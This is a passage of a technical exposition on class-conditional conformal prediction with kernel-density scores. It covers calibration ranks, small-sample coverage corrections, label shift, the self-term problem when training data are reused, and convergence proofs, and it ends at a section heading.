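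The proof does not assume that $\hat p$ is accurate. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), the source of the guarantee that Hechtlinger and colleagues state, notes that the data need not even have a density. That paper covers prediction for numerical outcomes, but the ranking argument is the same. The guarantee offers little protection against outliers, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a class follows the normal distribution $N(0,1)$ and a badly broken estimator scores each point by its distance from 0, so that the least typical points score highest. With a large calibration set and $\alpha=0.05$, the class rejects inputs between about $-0.063$ and $0.063$ and accepts everything else. It covers 95 percent of its own inputs, as guaranteed, but also accepts $x=12$.

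The proof requires the scoring function, and everything that goes into it, to be independent of the calibration examples. Choosing the bandwidth that looks best on the calibration set violates this condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a similar case as an exercise, in which choosing the better of two models on the calibration data removes the guarantee.

The network that supplies the features is also part of the function. Xception was trained on the ImageNet training images, which moved their features closer to the rest of their class, so splitting those images afterwards does not give a proper calibration set. Xception was not trained on ImageNet's validation images, but there are only 50 per class.

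### The same rule as a p-value

The method can also report how well an input fits each class, which is more informative than a yes or no. The conformal p-value of label $y$ is

$$p_y(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\le \hat p(x\mid y)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration examples of class $y$ whose density is no higher than that of the new input. The added 1 counts the new input itself. The label belongs in the prediction set if $p_y(x)>\alpha$. This is the same rule as before, since the p-value is at most $\alpha$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores are at or below the new score. In the example with nine calibration examples, the input at 0.3 has a p-value of 0.3. The input at 5 has a p-value of 0.2, so the class refuses it at $\alpha=0.2$.

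The p-value depends only on rank and can't go below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples in the class, so it can't distinguish between inputs that score lower than every calibration example. With nine calibration examples, for instance, inputs at 7 and 700 both have a p-value of 0.1 if they score lower than all nine. At $\alpha=0.05$, the test can never reject an input for a class with fewer than 19 calibration examples.

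Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, uses this p-value and keeps a label only if it exceeds the permitted miss rate $\alpha$. Hechtlinger and colleagues, in their general description of conformal prediction, keep a label if its p-value is at least $\alpha$. Both rules have the guaranteed coverage, and they differ only if $\alpha(n+1)$ is a whole number. For example, with 19 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, the smallest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, so Hechtlinger and colleagues' rule would never exclude the label.

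For a single class, the p-value is enough on its own to test for outliers. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this test for clean, unlabeled data. It flags a new input whose score ranks among the most unusual fraction $\alpha$, and on average it wrongly flags at most a fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs. With $K$ classes, an input receives the empty set when all $K$ tests reject it.

### The correction for small samples

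Hechtlinger and colleagues' threshold formula does not quite give the coverage they claim. It uses the score with rank $\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1$, but the proof requires rank $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$.

With 50 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.05$, the printed formula requires at least 47.5 scores to reach the threshold, so it takes the third-lowest score, which 48 reach. A new input from the class falls below it with probability 3/51, so coverage is $48/51=0.941$. The corrected rule takes the second-lowest score, and coverage is $49/51=0.961$. The paper's Proposition 2 states that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution and sample size, but this is true only with the corrected rule.

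The printed formula is too loose. It covers 95 percent of the calibration examples but doesn't account for the new input, which is one more draw from the class and may itself be among the lowest. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for this by requiring the share of calibration examples below the threshold to be at most $\alpha-(1-\alpha)/n$. For 50 examples this limit is 0.031, which allows only one example below the threshold.

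These are the ranks and the average coverage at $\alpha=0.05$, assuming no ties:

| Calibration examples | Rank in the printed formula | Coverage | Corrected rank | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.950 | 1 | 0.950 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.905 | 1 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.941 | 2 | 0.961 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.941 | 5 | 0.950 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 0.949 | 50 | 0.950 |

At this $\alpha$ the two formulas agree only when $n+1$ is a multiple of 20. The shortfall is at most $(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$, so it hardly matters for a class with 1,000 calibration examples, but it can be several percentage points for a class with 20.

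Software can add a further error, because many quantile functions interpolate between neighbouring scores. For 50 scores and $\alpha=0.05$, the default in NumPy, a widely used Python library, gives a value between the third-lowest and fourth-lowest scores, and coverage drops to between 0.922 and 0.941. Sorting the scores and picking the one with rank $k$ is safer.

### Coverage with one particular calibration set

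The coverage figures so far are averages over all the calibration sets a user might draw. In practice, the user draws one set and keeps the thresholds computed from it, so the actual coverage may be above or below the average.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, give the example of a class with 10 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90 percent. Here $k=1$, so the threshold is the lowest of the ten scores, and coverage averages $10/11=0.909$. But if all ten examples come from the 80 percent of the class with the highest scores, the threshold lies inside that range and coverage is below 80 percent. This happens with probability $0.8^{10}=0.107$, so about one such class in nine would fall short of the target by more than ten points.

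The same reasoning works for any rank. Replace each calibration score by the share of the class that scores lower. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these shares are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the miss rate of the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of them. The coverage of a fixed calibration set therefore follows a known distribution,

$$P\{Y\in C(X)\mid Y=y,\ \text{calibration set}\}\ \sim\ \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-k,\ k),$$

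with mean $1-k/(n+1)$ and a variance of roughly $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. The case with ten examples is Beta(10, 1). Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but this result needs independent examples.

For 50 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, coverage under the corrected rule follows a Beta(49, 2) distribution. It has a 28 percent chance of falling below 95 percent and a 3.4 percent chance of falling below 90 percent, compared with 54 and 11 percent under the printed formula. The correction helps a lot, but more than a quarter of such classes would still miss the 95 percent target.

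A user who wants more assurance can choose a lower threshold. Coverage falls below $1-\alpha$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration examples come from the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$ of the class. The number of such examples follows a binomial distribution, which Vovk uses to find how far to lower the threshold to reach the target with a given probability. With 50 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, taking the lowest score as the threshold gives at least 95 percent coverage in 92 percent of calibration sets. The average coverage rises to 98 percent, and the acceptance region becomes larger.

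Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of missing the target. It requires many more calibration examples when $\alpha$ is small. For $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the adjusted $\alpha$ is positive only with more than 460 examples, while the exact calculation needs only 45.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With that many, coverage at a 90 percent target typically lies between 88 and 92 percent. Their figure is for a single threshold, so the method with one threshold per class would need about 1,000 examples in every class, and an ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images.

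### Different miss rates for different classes

Since each class has its own threshold, it can also have its own permitted miss rate $\alpha_y$. Using the score with rank $\lfloor\alpha_y(n+1)\rfloor$ as the threshold guarantees class $y$ a coverage of at least $1-\alpha_y$. The overall miss rate is then at most $\sum_y p(y)\,\alpha_y$.

Vovk motivates this with spam filtering, where mistaking a genuine email for spam usually does much more harm than the reverse. A user might allow a miss rate of 1 percent for genuine email and 10 percent for spam. If 60 percent of messages are genuine, the filter omits the true label from at most 4.6 percent of all messages. The stricter rate needs more data, because the filter needs at least 99 calibration examples of genuine email before it can rule out the genuine label for any message.

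Lowering the miss rate for one class also affects outliers and inputs from other classes. In the example with normal classes centred at 0 and 4, lowering $\alpha_1$ from 0.05 to 0.01 widens the first class's acceptance region to $[-2.58,\,2.58]$. The share of second-class inputs that receive the first label rises from 2.1 to 7.7 percent. An outlier at $-2.3$, which previously got the empty set, now gets the first label. A user who lowers the miss rate for an important class should therefore expect to detect fewer outliers near that class.

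### What the split costs

Each example can be used to fit the density or to set the threshold, but not both. Hechtlinger and colleagues warn that splitting can lead to larger prediction sets. A density fitted to fewer examples ranks points less accurately, so an acceptance region may have to take in more of feature space to cover the same share of the class. Splitting an ImageNet class in half would leave 600 images for each task. With 600 calibration images and $\alpha=0.05$, the class's coverage would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so the threshold would be fairly stable and the split would mostly reduce the accuracy of the density estimate.

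The coverage guarantee no longer holds if the user refits the density to all the examples after setting the threshold. The threshold was chosen by its rank among the held-out scores from the old density estimate, and its rank among scores from the new estimate is unknown.

Full conformal prediction does not split the data. For each candidate label, it adds the new input to that class's examples, refits the estimate to all of them, and ranks the new input's score among the $n_y+1$ scores. The estimate treats all these examples alike, so the ranking argument still holds. Refitting is usually far too slow when it requires training a network again for every input and label.

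Recomputing the densities with $x$ added to the class takes much less computation when they come from a kernel density estimate on features from a fixed network. Adding $x$ adds one bump, which raises the unscaled sum of bump heights at each example $x_i$ by $\kappa((x_i-x)/h)$. If the bump is symmetric, the program already computes these heights to find the density at $x$. If it has also stored the original sums, it needs only one more addition and one comparison per example. The calibration set would then be unnecessary, although the images must still be ones that weren't used to train the network.

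The split version has one theoretical advantage, which is that its coverage follows a Beta distribution. For full conformal prediction, by contrast, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that gives zero coverage on a share of training sets close to $\alpha$, even though average coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. Their score is highly artificial, and they expect that ordinary scores will often behave better.

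### When new data differ from the calibration data

The ranking argument relies only on comparisons between a new input of class $y$ and older inputs of class $y$, so it holds however the class frequencies change, as long as each $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. In the spam example, if spam grows from 40 to 90 percent of messages, the coverage of each class is unaffected. The limit on the overall miss rate rises from 4.6 to 9.1 percent only because spam, which has the looser limit, is now more common. If every class had the same $\alpha$, the marginal guarantee would not change.

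A single threshold for all classes may not maintain coverage when the class proportions differ between calibration and test data. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) compared pooled and class-by-class calibration on CIFAR images, using a calibration set of 2,000 that was 10 percent birds, 30 percent cats and 60 percent dogs. Each test batch contained two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, p-values computed separately for each class maintained the target coverage, while p-values from the pooled calibration set could miss it by a wide margin.

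Reweighting the calibration examples can correct a pooled threshold for changed class frequencies, but this requires the ratio of new to old frequencies for each class. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) compared separate and pooled thresholds in simulations with about 350 calibration examples. When class frequencies stayed the same, separate thresholds gave larger sets because they meet a stronger requirement. When the frequencies changed and the pooled method received the true ratios, the sets were about equally large. Separate thresholds therefore seem the better choice when the user expects frequencies to change and can't estimate by how much.

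Class-wise coverage also holds for the known classes when new kinds of input appear, as long as the density of each known class stays fixed. *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (2023) makes this assumption in a model where class frequencies change and outliers appear. The guarantee does not apply to the outliers, which have no true label that a set could contain.

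A change in $p(x\mid y)$ breaks the guarantee. If a class moves from $N(0,1)$ to $N(1,1)$ after calibration, the coverage of the region $[-1.96,\,1.96]$ falls from 95 to 83 percent. More calibration examples from the old distribution would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. Some changes are harmless. For example, coverage rises if a class becomes more concentrated around its old centre. But we cannot tell from the calibration set which kind of change has occurred.

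Hechtlinger and colleagues tested such a case with photographs of faces. They trained a network to classify gender on CelebA, a collection of aligned celebrity portraits, and tested it on IMDB-Wiki, where poses vary much more. Its accuracy fell from 96.3 to 57.7 percent. With density-based sets on CelebA, coverage was close to $1-\alpha$ and almost all the misses were empty sets. They also describe the IMDB-Wiki results as "valid and sensible". At high settings of $1-\alpha$, the sets there contained the true label much more than 57.7 percent of the time.

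The coverage guarantee does not apply to these results, because the photographs within each gender now follow a different distribution, though the results may well still be sensible. The comparison with 57.7 percent also makes the method look better than it is, because many of the sets contained both genders and so were certain to include the correct one.

Han and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs from the new environment do not solve the problem in general. Suppose the new inputs fall into two regions, and the old density estimate for class $y$ is high in one and low in the other. Class $y$ may occupy only the high-density region, in which case its threshold can stay high, or it may occupy both, in which case the threshold must come down. The unlabelled inputs can look the same in both cases, depending on how the other classes are distributed. A method that guarantees coverage in both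 cases must often include $y$ in its prediction sets for inputs in the low-density region, which makes those sets larger than necessary in the first case.

The remedy is to label some of the new inputs and set the thresholds again. Han and colleagues show that the number of labels needed per class is proportional to $(\log K)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the user will accept in any threshold, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many labels.

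## Why reusing the training data gives only asymptotic coverage

Holding examples out for calibration leaves fewer for estimating the density. Hechtlinger and colleagues start with a version of the method that holds none out. It fits the density of class $y$ to all $n$ examples of that class, computes the estimated density at those same examples, and uses a low quantile of these scores as the threshold. Coverage tends to $1-\alpha$ as the number of examples in every class grows, but it is not guaranteed for a fixed number of examples and can be close to zero.

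The ranking argument does not apply here because the density estimate was fitted to the old examples but not to the new input, so the new input's score is not exchangeable with theirs.

### The self-term

At a training example $x_i$, the kernel density estimate is

$$\hat p(x_i\mid y)=\frac{\kappa(0)}{n h^d}+\frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{j\ne i}\kappa\!\left(\frac{x_i-x_j}{h}\right).$$

The first part is the self-term, the height of the example's own bump at its centre. A new input has no bump of its own, so its score comes only from other points. The self-term makes every training score at least $\kappa(0)/(nh^d)$, so the threshold is also at least that large.

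Suppose a class has 1,000 examples with 100 independent standard normal features, and the estimate uses normal bumps with $h=1$, an ordinary bandwidth close to the 0.94 that Scott's rule gives. The difference between two examples has variance 2 in each feature, so one example's bump is on average lower at the other example than at its own center by a factor of $\sqrt3$ per feature. Over 100 features the factor is $3^{50}$, so each of the other examples adds on average $1.4\times10^{-24}$ times the self-term, and all 999 together add about $1.4\times10^{-21}$ times the self-term.

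The training scores are practically equal to the self-term, while a new member of the class has an expected score of $1.4\times10^{-21}$ times the self-term. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches $a$ times its mean with probability at most $1/a$. The new member therefore reaches the threshold with probability at most $1.4\times10^{-21}$. The threshold accepts at least 95 percent of the training examples but rejects almost every new member of the class.

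The effect depends strongly on the number of features. For 1,000 standard normal examples and $h=1$, the expected total from the other examples is:

| Features | Total from the other examples, in self-terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 577 |
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.017 |
| 100 | $1.4\times10^{-21}$ |

With one feature, the self-term lowers coverage by only about 0.04 percentage points, but with 20 features, coverage is at most 1.7 percent. Real features are usually correlated, so the effect depends on how many directions the class actually varies in, which may be far smaller than $d$.

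A wider bump or more data would eventually help. Together, the other examples contribute about $n\,\{h^2/(2+h^2)\}^{d/2}$ times the self-term. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, matching the self-term takes a bandwidth of about 3.7, which makes each bump nearly four times as wide as the class. With the same number of features and a bandwidth of 1, it would take about $7\times10^{23}$ examples.

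This probably rules out the same-data threshold for the ImageNet experiment, which has 2,048 features and about 1,200 images per class. Hechtlinger and colleagues do not say which threshold they used there, but their published training algorithm splits the data. They also report that accuracy on validation images changes linearly with $\alpha$, which would be hard to explain if the thresholds included large self-terms.

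Nearest-neighbour scores have a similar problem, because a training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, if the program counts it. If the score is the distance to the first neighbour, every training distance is then zero, and the program rejects every new point for that class except exact copies of training examples. If the score uses the sixth neighbour, the program in effect compares the distance to the fifth-nearest other example for training points with the distance to the sixth-nearest example for new points.

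### Removing the self-term

The simplest remedy is to leave each example out of its own score:

$$\hat p_{-i}(x_i\mid y)=\frac{1}{(n-1)h^d}\sum_{j\ne i}\kappa\!\left(\frac{x_i-x_j}{h}\right).$$

This needs no new training and no extra distances, because it only drops one term from each sum.

Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2013), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets*, instead keep the self-term in the scores and lower the threshold. Let $x_{(k)}$ be the training example with the $k$-th lowest score, where $k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$. Their threshold is

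$$\hat p(x_{(k)}\mid y)-\frac{\psi}{n h^d},\qquad \psi=\sup_{u,u'}|\kappa(u)-\kappa(u')|.$$

The number $\psi$ is the difference between the maximum and minimum heights of the bump. For a normal bump this is $\kappa(0)$, so the correction subtracts exactly one self-term. The two remedies therefore differ only in their divisor, which is $n-1$ for the usual leave-one-out threshold and $n$ for the lowered one. With 1,000 examples, the leave-one-out threshold is 0.1 percent higher.

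Lowering the threshold by this small amount guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution and every sample size. The proof compares the lowered threshold with full conformal prediction, which adds the new input $x$ to the class before ranking the scores. Every point's score then includes a self-term, and these cancel in the comparison. Each old example $x_i$ also gains a contribution from the bump at $x$. The lowered threshold leaves out this gain, and leaving it out can only make the old examples rank lower relative to $x$, so the lowered threshold accepts every input that full conformal prediction accepts. Full conformal prediction also accepts every input that passes the uncorrected threshold $\hat p(x_{(k)}\mid y)$, so its acceptance region lies between those of the two thresholds.

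Lei and colleagues' lemma needs a small correction. Their version of full conformal prediction also keeps an input whose p-value equals $k/(n+1)$. With 19 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, this rule never rejects an input, so its region cannot lie inside the bounded region of the lowered threshold. The lemma holds if inputs are kept only when their p-value exceeds $\alpha$. The coverage of the lowered threshold is the same under both rules.

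For a kernel estimate on fixed features, the lowered threshold therefore gives an exact guarantee without splitting the data, as long as these examples were not used to train the network.

Computing the correction by subtraction can fail because of rounding. In the case with 100 features, the self-term is so much larger than the rest that ordinary 16-digit arithmetic stores the training score as the self-term alone. Subtracting the self-term then leaves a threshold of exactly zero, and the class accepts every input. Adding up the other examples' contributions directly, preferably as logarithms, avoids this rounding error.

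Lei and colleagues tested the thresholds on two elongated normal clouds that together form an L shape, and on a version with a third feature. The target was 90 percent coverage, and these are their averages over 100 repetitions, in percent:

| Features | Examples | Uncorrected threshold | Lowered threshold | Full conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 86.1 | 90.7 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 200 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
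| 2 | 1,000 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 200 | 88.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 90.0 |

The uncorrected threshold gives less than 90 percent coverage every time, and the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, as the asymptotic theory predicts. The two exact methods also fall below 90 percent in some cases, despite their guarantees, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

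The lowered threshold achieves its coverage by enlarging the region. With three features and 1,000 examples, its region had an average volume of 96, compared with 81 for the uncorrected threshold and 74 for full conformal prediction. The smallest possible region with 90 percent coverage has a volume of about 62. Lei and colleagues chose the bandwidths for full conformal prediction separately, so part of its difference from the other two methods may come from the bandwidths.

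Their medical example shows how lowering the threshold can weaken outlier detection. They took nine measurements from 458 benign and 241 malignant breast tumours and reduced them to two features. They then built a region with a 95 percent target from 358 benign cases, tested it on the other 100, and repeated this with 100 random splits. All three methods covered about 95 percent of the benign test cases. The uncorrected threshold wrongly accepted 0.4 percent of the malignant cases, full conformal prediction 1.4 percent and the lowered threshold 4.2 percent. With only two features and several hundred examples, the self-term does little harm, and removing it here let in more malignant cases without clearly improving coverage.

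They also tested an existing method that ranks points by the distance to their sixth-nearest neighbour. In the two-feature simulation, its coverage was 85.3 percent with 100 examples and 88.1 percent with 1,000, and it stayed below 90 percent for every choice of neighbour from the second to the twentieth. They do not say whether each example counted as its own neighbour, but the results are consistent with that. If it did, the method used the distance to the fifth-nearest other example instead of the sixth, which makes the threshold about 20 percent too high. In a two-dimensional normal class, the true density at a random member is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the peak, so a threshold 20 percent too high raises the miss rate from 10 to 12 percent. For the twentieth neighbour, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 10.5 percent.

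Excluding each example from its own list of neighbours would solve this problem. Adding the new input to the class can only shorten the old examples' neighbour distances. Ignoring that change makes the old examples look less typical, so the class accepts at least as many inputs as it would under full conformal prediction.

### The limit and its conditions

To say what the same-data threshold converges to, let $t_y$ be the largest density value that inputs of class $y$ reach with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The target region is the level set

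$$L_y=\{x:\ p(x\mid y)\ge t_y\}.$$

If the density has no flat stretch at height $t_y$, the region has probability exactly $1-\alpha$.

Proposition 1 of Hechtlinger and colleagues concerns marginal coverage with a fixed number of classes $K$. It states that

$$\big|P\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big|\ \to\ 0\quad\text{in probability, as }\min_y n_y\to\infty.$$

The probability inside the absolute value bars is the coverage for new inputs, given a fixed training set. It varies from one training set to another, and convergence in probability means that large deviations from $1-\alpha$ become rare as the smallest class grows.

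They take their conditions from Cadre, Pelletier and Pudlo (2009), *Clustering by Estimation of Density Level Sets at a Fixed Probability*. Cadre (2006), *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, set out similar conditions, but with a threshold chosen so that the region where the estimated density exceeds it holds a given share of the estimated probability. This threshold is harder to compute because finding it requires integrating the density estimate over a region of feature space. The 2009 paper replaced it with a simple estimate, which according to Lei and colleagues gives the region of the uncorrected threshold. A later paper, *Estimation of density level sets with a given probability content* (2013), also analyses regions whose threshold and density estimate come from the same sample.

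The table lists the conditions, together with what coverage alone requires.

| Condition | In plain words | What coverage alone requires |
|---|---|---|
| $p(x\mid y)$ is twice continuously differentiable and falls to zero far away | The density is smooth, without jumps or corners | It is continuous and falls to zero |
| The gradient is not zero where $p(x\mid y)=t_y$ | The density slopes at the edge of the target region | Not needed |
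| The volume where $p(x\mid y)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $t_y$ shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$ | The density has no flat stretch at the threshold | Needed for the proof below |
| $nh^d/(\log n)^{16}\to\infty$ | The number of examples within a bandwidth of a typical point keeps growing | $nh^d/\log n\to\infty$ |
| $nh^{d+4}(\log n)^2\to0$ | The bandwidth shrinks so fast that blurring matters less than random error | $h\to0$ |

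The stricter conditions are used to find the exact rate at which the estimated region approaches the target. Cadre's proof that the threshold converges does not use the gradient condition. Lei and colleagues also note that their thresholds and regions still converge if $h\to0$ and $nh^d/\log n\to\infty$, though no longer at the best rate.

The difference matters in practice because Scott's rule satisfies the weaker conditions but not the last one in the table. It makes $h$ proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, so $nh^{d+4}$ stays constant. The power of 16 also makes the ratio $nh^d/(\log n)^{16}$ very small at ordinary sample sizes. Even with $h=1$, the ratio rises above one only at about $10^{29}$ examples. This does not show that the method fails with fewer examples, because the condition describes a limit and the power comes from the proof technique.

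The second part of Cadre's condition on flat stretches concerns densities close to zero. Cadre points out that, together with continuity, it implies that the class occupies a bounded region of feature space. Hechtlinger and colleagues also assume a bounded feature space. A normally distributed class therefore does not strictly meet the published conditions, although its coverage still converges.

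Smoothness is harder to justify for features from a trained network. Lei and colleagues note that the nine original measurements in the breast cancer data concentrate near a lower-dimensional subset. If a class lies exactly on such a subset, it has no density in the full space, so the proposition does not apply, although the guarantee for split thresholds still holds.

None of these conditions determines the bandwidth for a particular dataset. Lei and colleagues use half of the examples to build a region for each candidate bandwidth, and choose the bandwidth whose region has the smallest volume. They then build the final region from the other half, so the exact guarantee still holds, whether they use full conformal prediction or the lowered threshold. Their preprint also describes a version without the split. In that version, each of the $m$ candidate regions gets a permitted miss rate of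 $\alpha/m$, so the chosen region misses with probability at most $\alpha$. With ten candidates and $\alpha=0.05$, each region needs 99.5 percent coverage, and full conformal prediction needs at least 199 examples before it can reject any point. Both versions require computing volumes, which is easy in two dimensions and very hard in 2,048.

### Why coverage converges

Hechtlinger and colleagues' proof has two gaps. First, they write marginal coverage as the sum of the class coverages, without multiplying each by the class frequency $p(y)$. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha=0.05$, that sum is about 950, which cannot be a probability. Second, they define the estimated region with the true threshold $t_y$, although the method has to use the estimate $\hat t_y$. They state, with references, that $\hat t_y$ converges to $t_y$, but they don't use this in the proof.

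The repair below is not theirs. Its first three steps use the same two error terms as the proof by Lei and colleagues. For a single class $y$ with $n$ examples, let $p$ and $\hat p$ be the true and estimated densities, $t$ and $\hat t$ the true and estimated thresholds, and $G(s)$ the probability that an input of this class has true density below $s$. Assume that $p$ is continuous, falls to zero far from the origin and has no flat stretch at height $t$, and that the bandwidth meets the two weaker conditions.

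**Step 1: the density estimate converges uniformly.** Let $R_n$ be the largest difference between $\hat p(x)$ and $p(x)$ over all $x$. Part of this difference is random error, which tends to zero because $nh^d/\log n\to\infty$. The rest comes from smoothing the density with bumps of width $h$, and it tends to zero because $h\to0$. Hence $R_n\to0$ in probability. Since $R_n$ bounds the error at every $x$, it also bounds the error at the training examples, whose estimates include self-terms that shrink to zero as $nh^d$ grows.

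**Step 2: the threshold converges.** The true densities at the training examples, $p(x_1),\dots,p(x_n)$, are independent draws from one distribution. Let $V_n$ be the largest difference, over all heights $s$, between the share of examples with true density at least $s$ and the probability $1-G(s)$. Then $V_n\to0$ by the uniform law of large numbers.

Take any small $\varepsilon>0$ and suppose that $R_n\le\varepsilon/2$. If $\hat t$ were above $t+\varepsilon$, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the examples would have estimated density above $t+\varepsilon$, and therefore true density above $t+\varepsilon/2$. That would require

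$$1-\alpha\ \le\ 1-G(t+\varepsilon/2)+V_n .$$

But $G(t+\varepsilon/2)$ is greater than $\alpha$, so the inequality fails once $V_n$ is small enough. If $\hat t$ were below $t-\varepsilon$, the share of examples with estimated density of at least $t-\varepsilon$ would be less than $1-\alpha$. These examples include every example with true density of at least $t-\varepsilon/2$, so $1-G(t-\varepsilon/2)-V_n$ would also have to be less than $1-\alpha$. This fails for small $V_n$ too, because $G(t-\varepsilon/2)$ is less than $\alpha$. Hence $\hat t\to t$ in probability.

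Both contradictions depend on $G$ increasing strictly around $t$. Continuity ensures this, because a continuous density that falls to zero takes every value between zero and its peak, and its value lies in any small interval in that range with positive probability.

**Step 3: the accepted region converges.** Let $D_n=R_n+|\hat t-t|$. If the estimated region and the target region disagree about a point $x$, then $\hat p(x)$ and $p(x)$ lie on different sides of their thresholds, which is possible only if $p(x)$ is within $D_n$ of $t$. The symmetric difference of the two regions, meaning the points that belong to exactly one of them, therefore satisfies

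$$\{x:\hat p(x)\ge\hat t\}\ \triangle\ \{x:p(x)\ge t\}\ \subseteq\ \{x:\ |p(x)-t|\le D_n\}.$$

As $D_n$ shrinks, the set on the right shrinks to the points with density exactly $t$. If the density has no flat stretch at $t$, these points have probability zero, so the probability of the symmetric difference tends to zero. Its volume also tends to zero, because once $D_n$ is below $t/2$, every point in the set has density at least $t/2$, so the set's volume is at most $2/t$ times its probability.

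**Step 4. Class-wise coverage converges.** The target region has probability $1-\alpha$. The estimated region's probability differs from this by at most the probability of the symmetric difference between the two regions, which tends to zero.

**Step 5: marginal coverage converges.** Let $c_y$ be the coverage of class $y$ for the given training set. Weighting by the class frequencies gives

$$\Big|\sum_{y=1}^{K}p(y)\,c_y-(1-\alpha)\Big|\ \le\ \sum_{y=1}^{K}p(y)\,\big|c_y-(1-\alpha)\big|\ \le\ \max_y\big|c_y-(1-\alpha)\big| .$$

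The maximum tends to zero because the number of classes is fixed and the smallest sample grows without limit. This completes the proof of Proposition 1. Step 4 also shows that the coverage of each class converges separately, which is more than the proposition states.

For a standard normal class with $\alpha=0.05$, the true threshold is 0.058. Suppose the density error $R_n$ is 0.005 and the threshold is off by 0.003, so $D_n=0.008$. The estimated and true regions can then disagree only where the true density is between 0.050 and 0.066, which is between 1.89 and 2.03 from the centre and contains about 1.6 percent of the class. Coverage is between 94.2 and 95.8 percent, because at worst the estimated region omits all of the part inside the true boundary or adds all of the part outside it.

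In 100 dimensions, the same errors would be far larger than the correct threshold. The density of a standard normal class at the edge of its 95 percent region is then about $10^{-27}$ of its peak. With 1,000 examples and $h=1$, the self-term is $10^{-3}$ of the same peak, or about $10^{24}$ times the correct threshold. Step 1 shows only that the error becomes small in absolute terms. To be useful, it must be small compared with $t_y$, which can itself be extremely small when there are many features.

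### What flat densities do

If the density is piecewise constant, the threshold may not converge even when the density is known exactly. Suppose a class has density 0.95 between 0 and 1, and 0.05 between 1 and 2. With $\alpha=0.05$, the target threshold is 0.95 and the target region is the first interval, which contains exactly 95 percent of the class.

Every training example has a score of either 0.95 or 0.05. The same-data threshold is 0.95 if at most 5 percent of the examples fall in the second interval, and 0.05 otherwise. With a large sample, each threshold occurs in about half of training sets, and adding more data does not change that. Coverage is 95 percent with the higher threshold and 100 percent with the lower one.

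Step 2 fails in this example because $G$ equals $\alpha$ at every height between the two levels, so the data cannot determine where the threshold belongs. The jump in the density makes this possible. A continuous density can still have a flat stretch, but then the threshold converges and the problem arises in step 3 instead.

The simplest case is a class distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, ignoring edge effects. The true density is 1 everywhere, so the estimated density varies between points only because of random error. With 10,000 examples and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.01, the estimate varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.053, and the threshold is about 0.92. This threshold excludes scattered patches of the interval where the training examples happen to be sparse.

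A second training set would produce different patches, and the two acceptance regions would disagree on about 11 percent of the interval. With more data, the disagreement falls only to about 9.5 percent. More generally, Lei and colleagues explain that if the density equals the threshold on a set with positive volume, the region's error does not shrink to zero unless the threshold is exactly right.

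In the uniform example, coverage converges even though the region does not. The self-term is about 0.004, or 0.075 standard deviations of the random error, so a normal approximation gives a miss rate of 5.8 percent and coverage of about 94.2 percent. As $nh$ grows, the self-term shrinks faster than the random error, and coverage approaches 95 percent. The absence of flat stretches is therefore sufficient, but not always necessary, for coverage to converge. The unstable region would still be a problem for a user who reads the empty set as an outlier warning, because chance variation in the training set would determine which ordinary inputs trigger a false alarm.

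## How fast coverage and the accepted region converge

A class's acceptance region can have the right coverage and still be far from the level set $L_y$, because coverage is only the share of the class that the region contains, whichever part that is. Outlier detection depends on the region being close to $L_y$, because an outlier that falls in a part of the region outside $L_y$ still gets a label.

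In the two-feature version of the L-shaped simulation in Lei and colleagues' 2011 preprint, full conformal prediction had almost exactly the right coverage with 200 examples, but the region's average area was 34.3, 22 percent more than the smallest possible area of 28.0. With 1,000 examples, the area was still 11 percent too large.

### Coverage with any number of features

With a split threshold, the coverage obtained from a calibration set follows the Beta distribution given earlier, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$ for $n$ calibration examples of the class. At $\alpha=0.05$ this is 2.2 percentage points for 100 examples, 0.7 for 1,000 and 0.2 for 10,000.

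The coverage error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples, so quadrupling $n$ halves the error. The number of input features doesn't affect this rate because the threshold depends only on the scores, and each score is a single number. The accuracy of the density estimate doesn't affect it either.

### The region needs far more data

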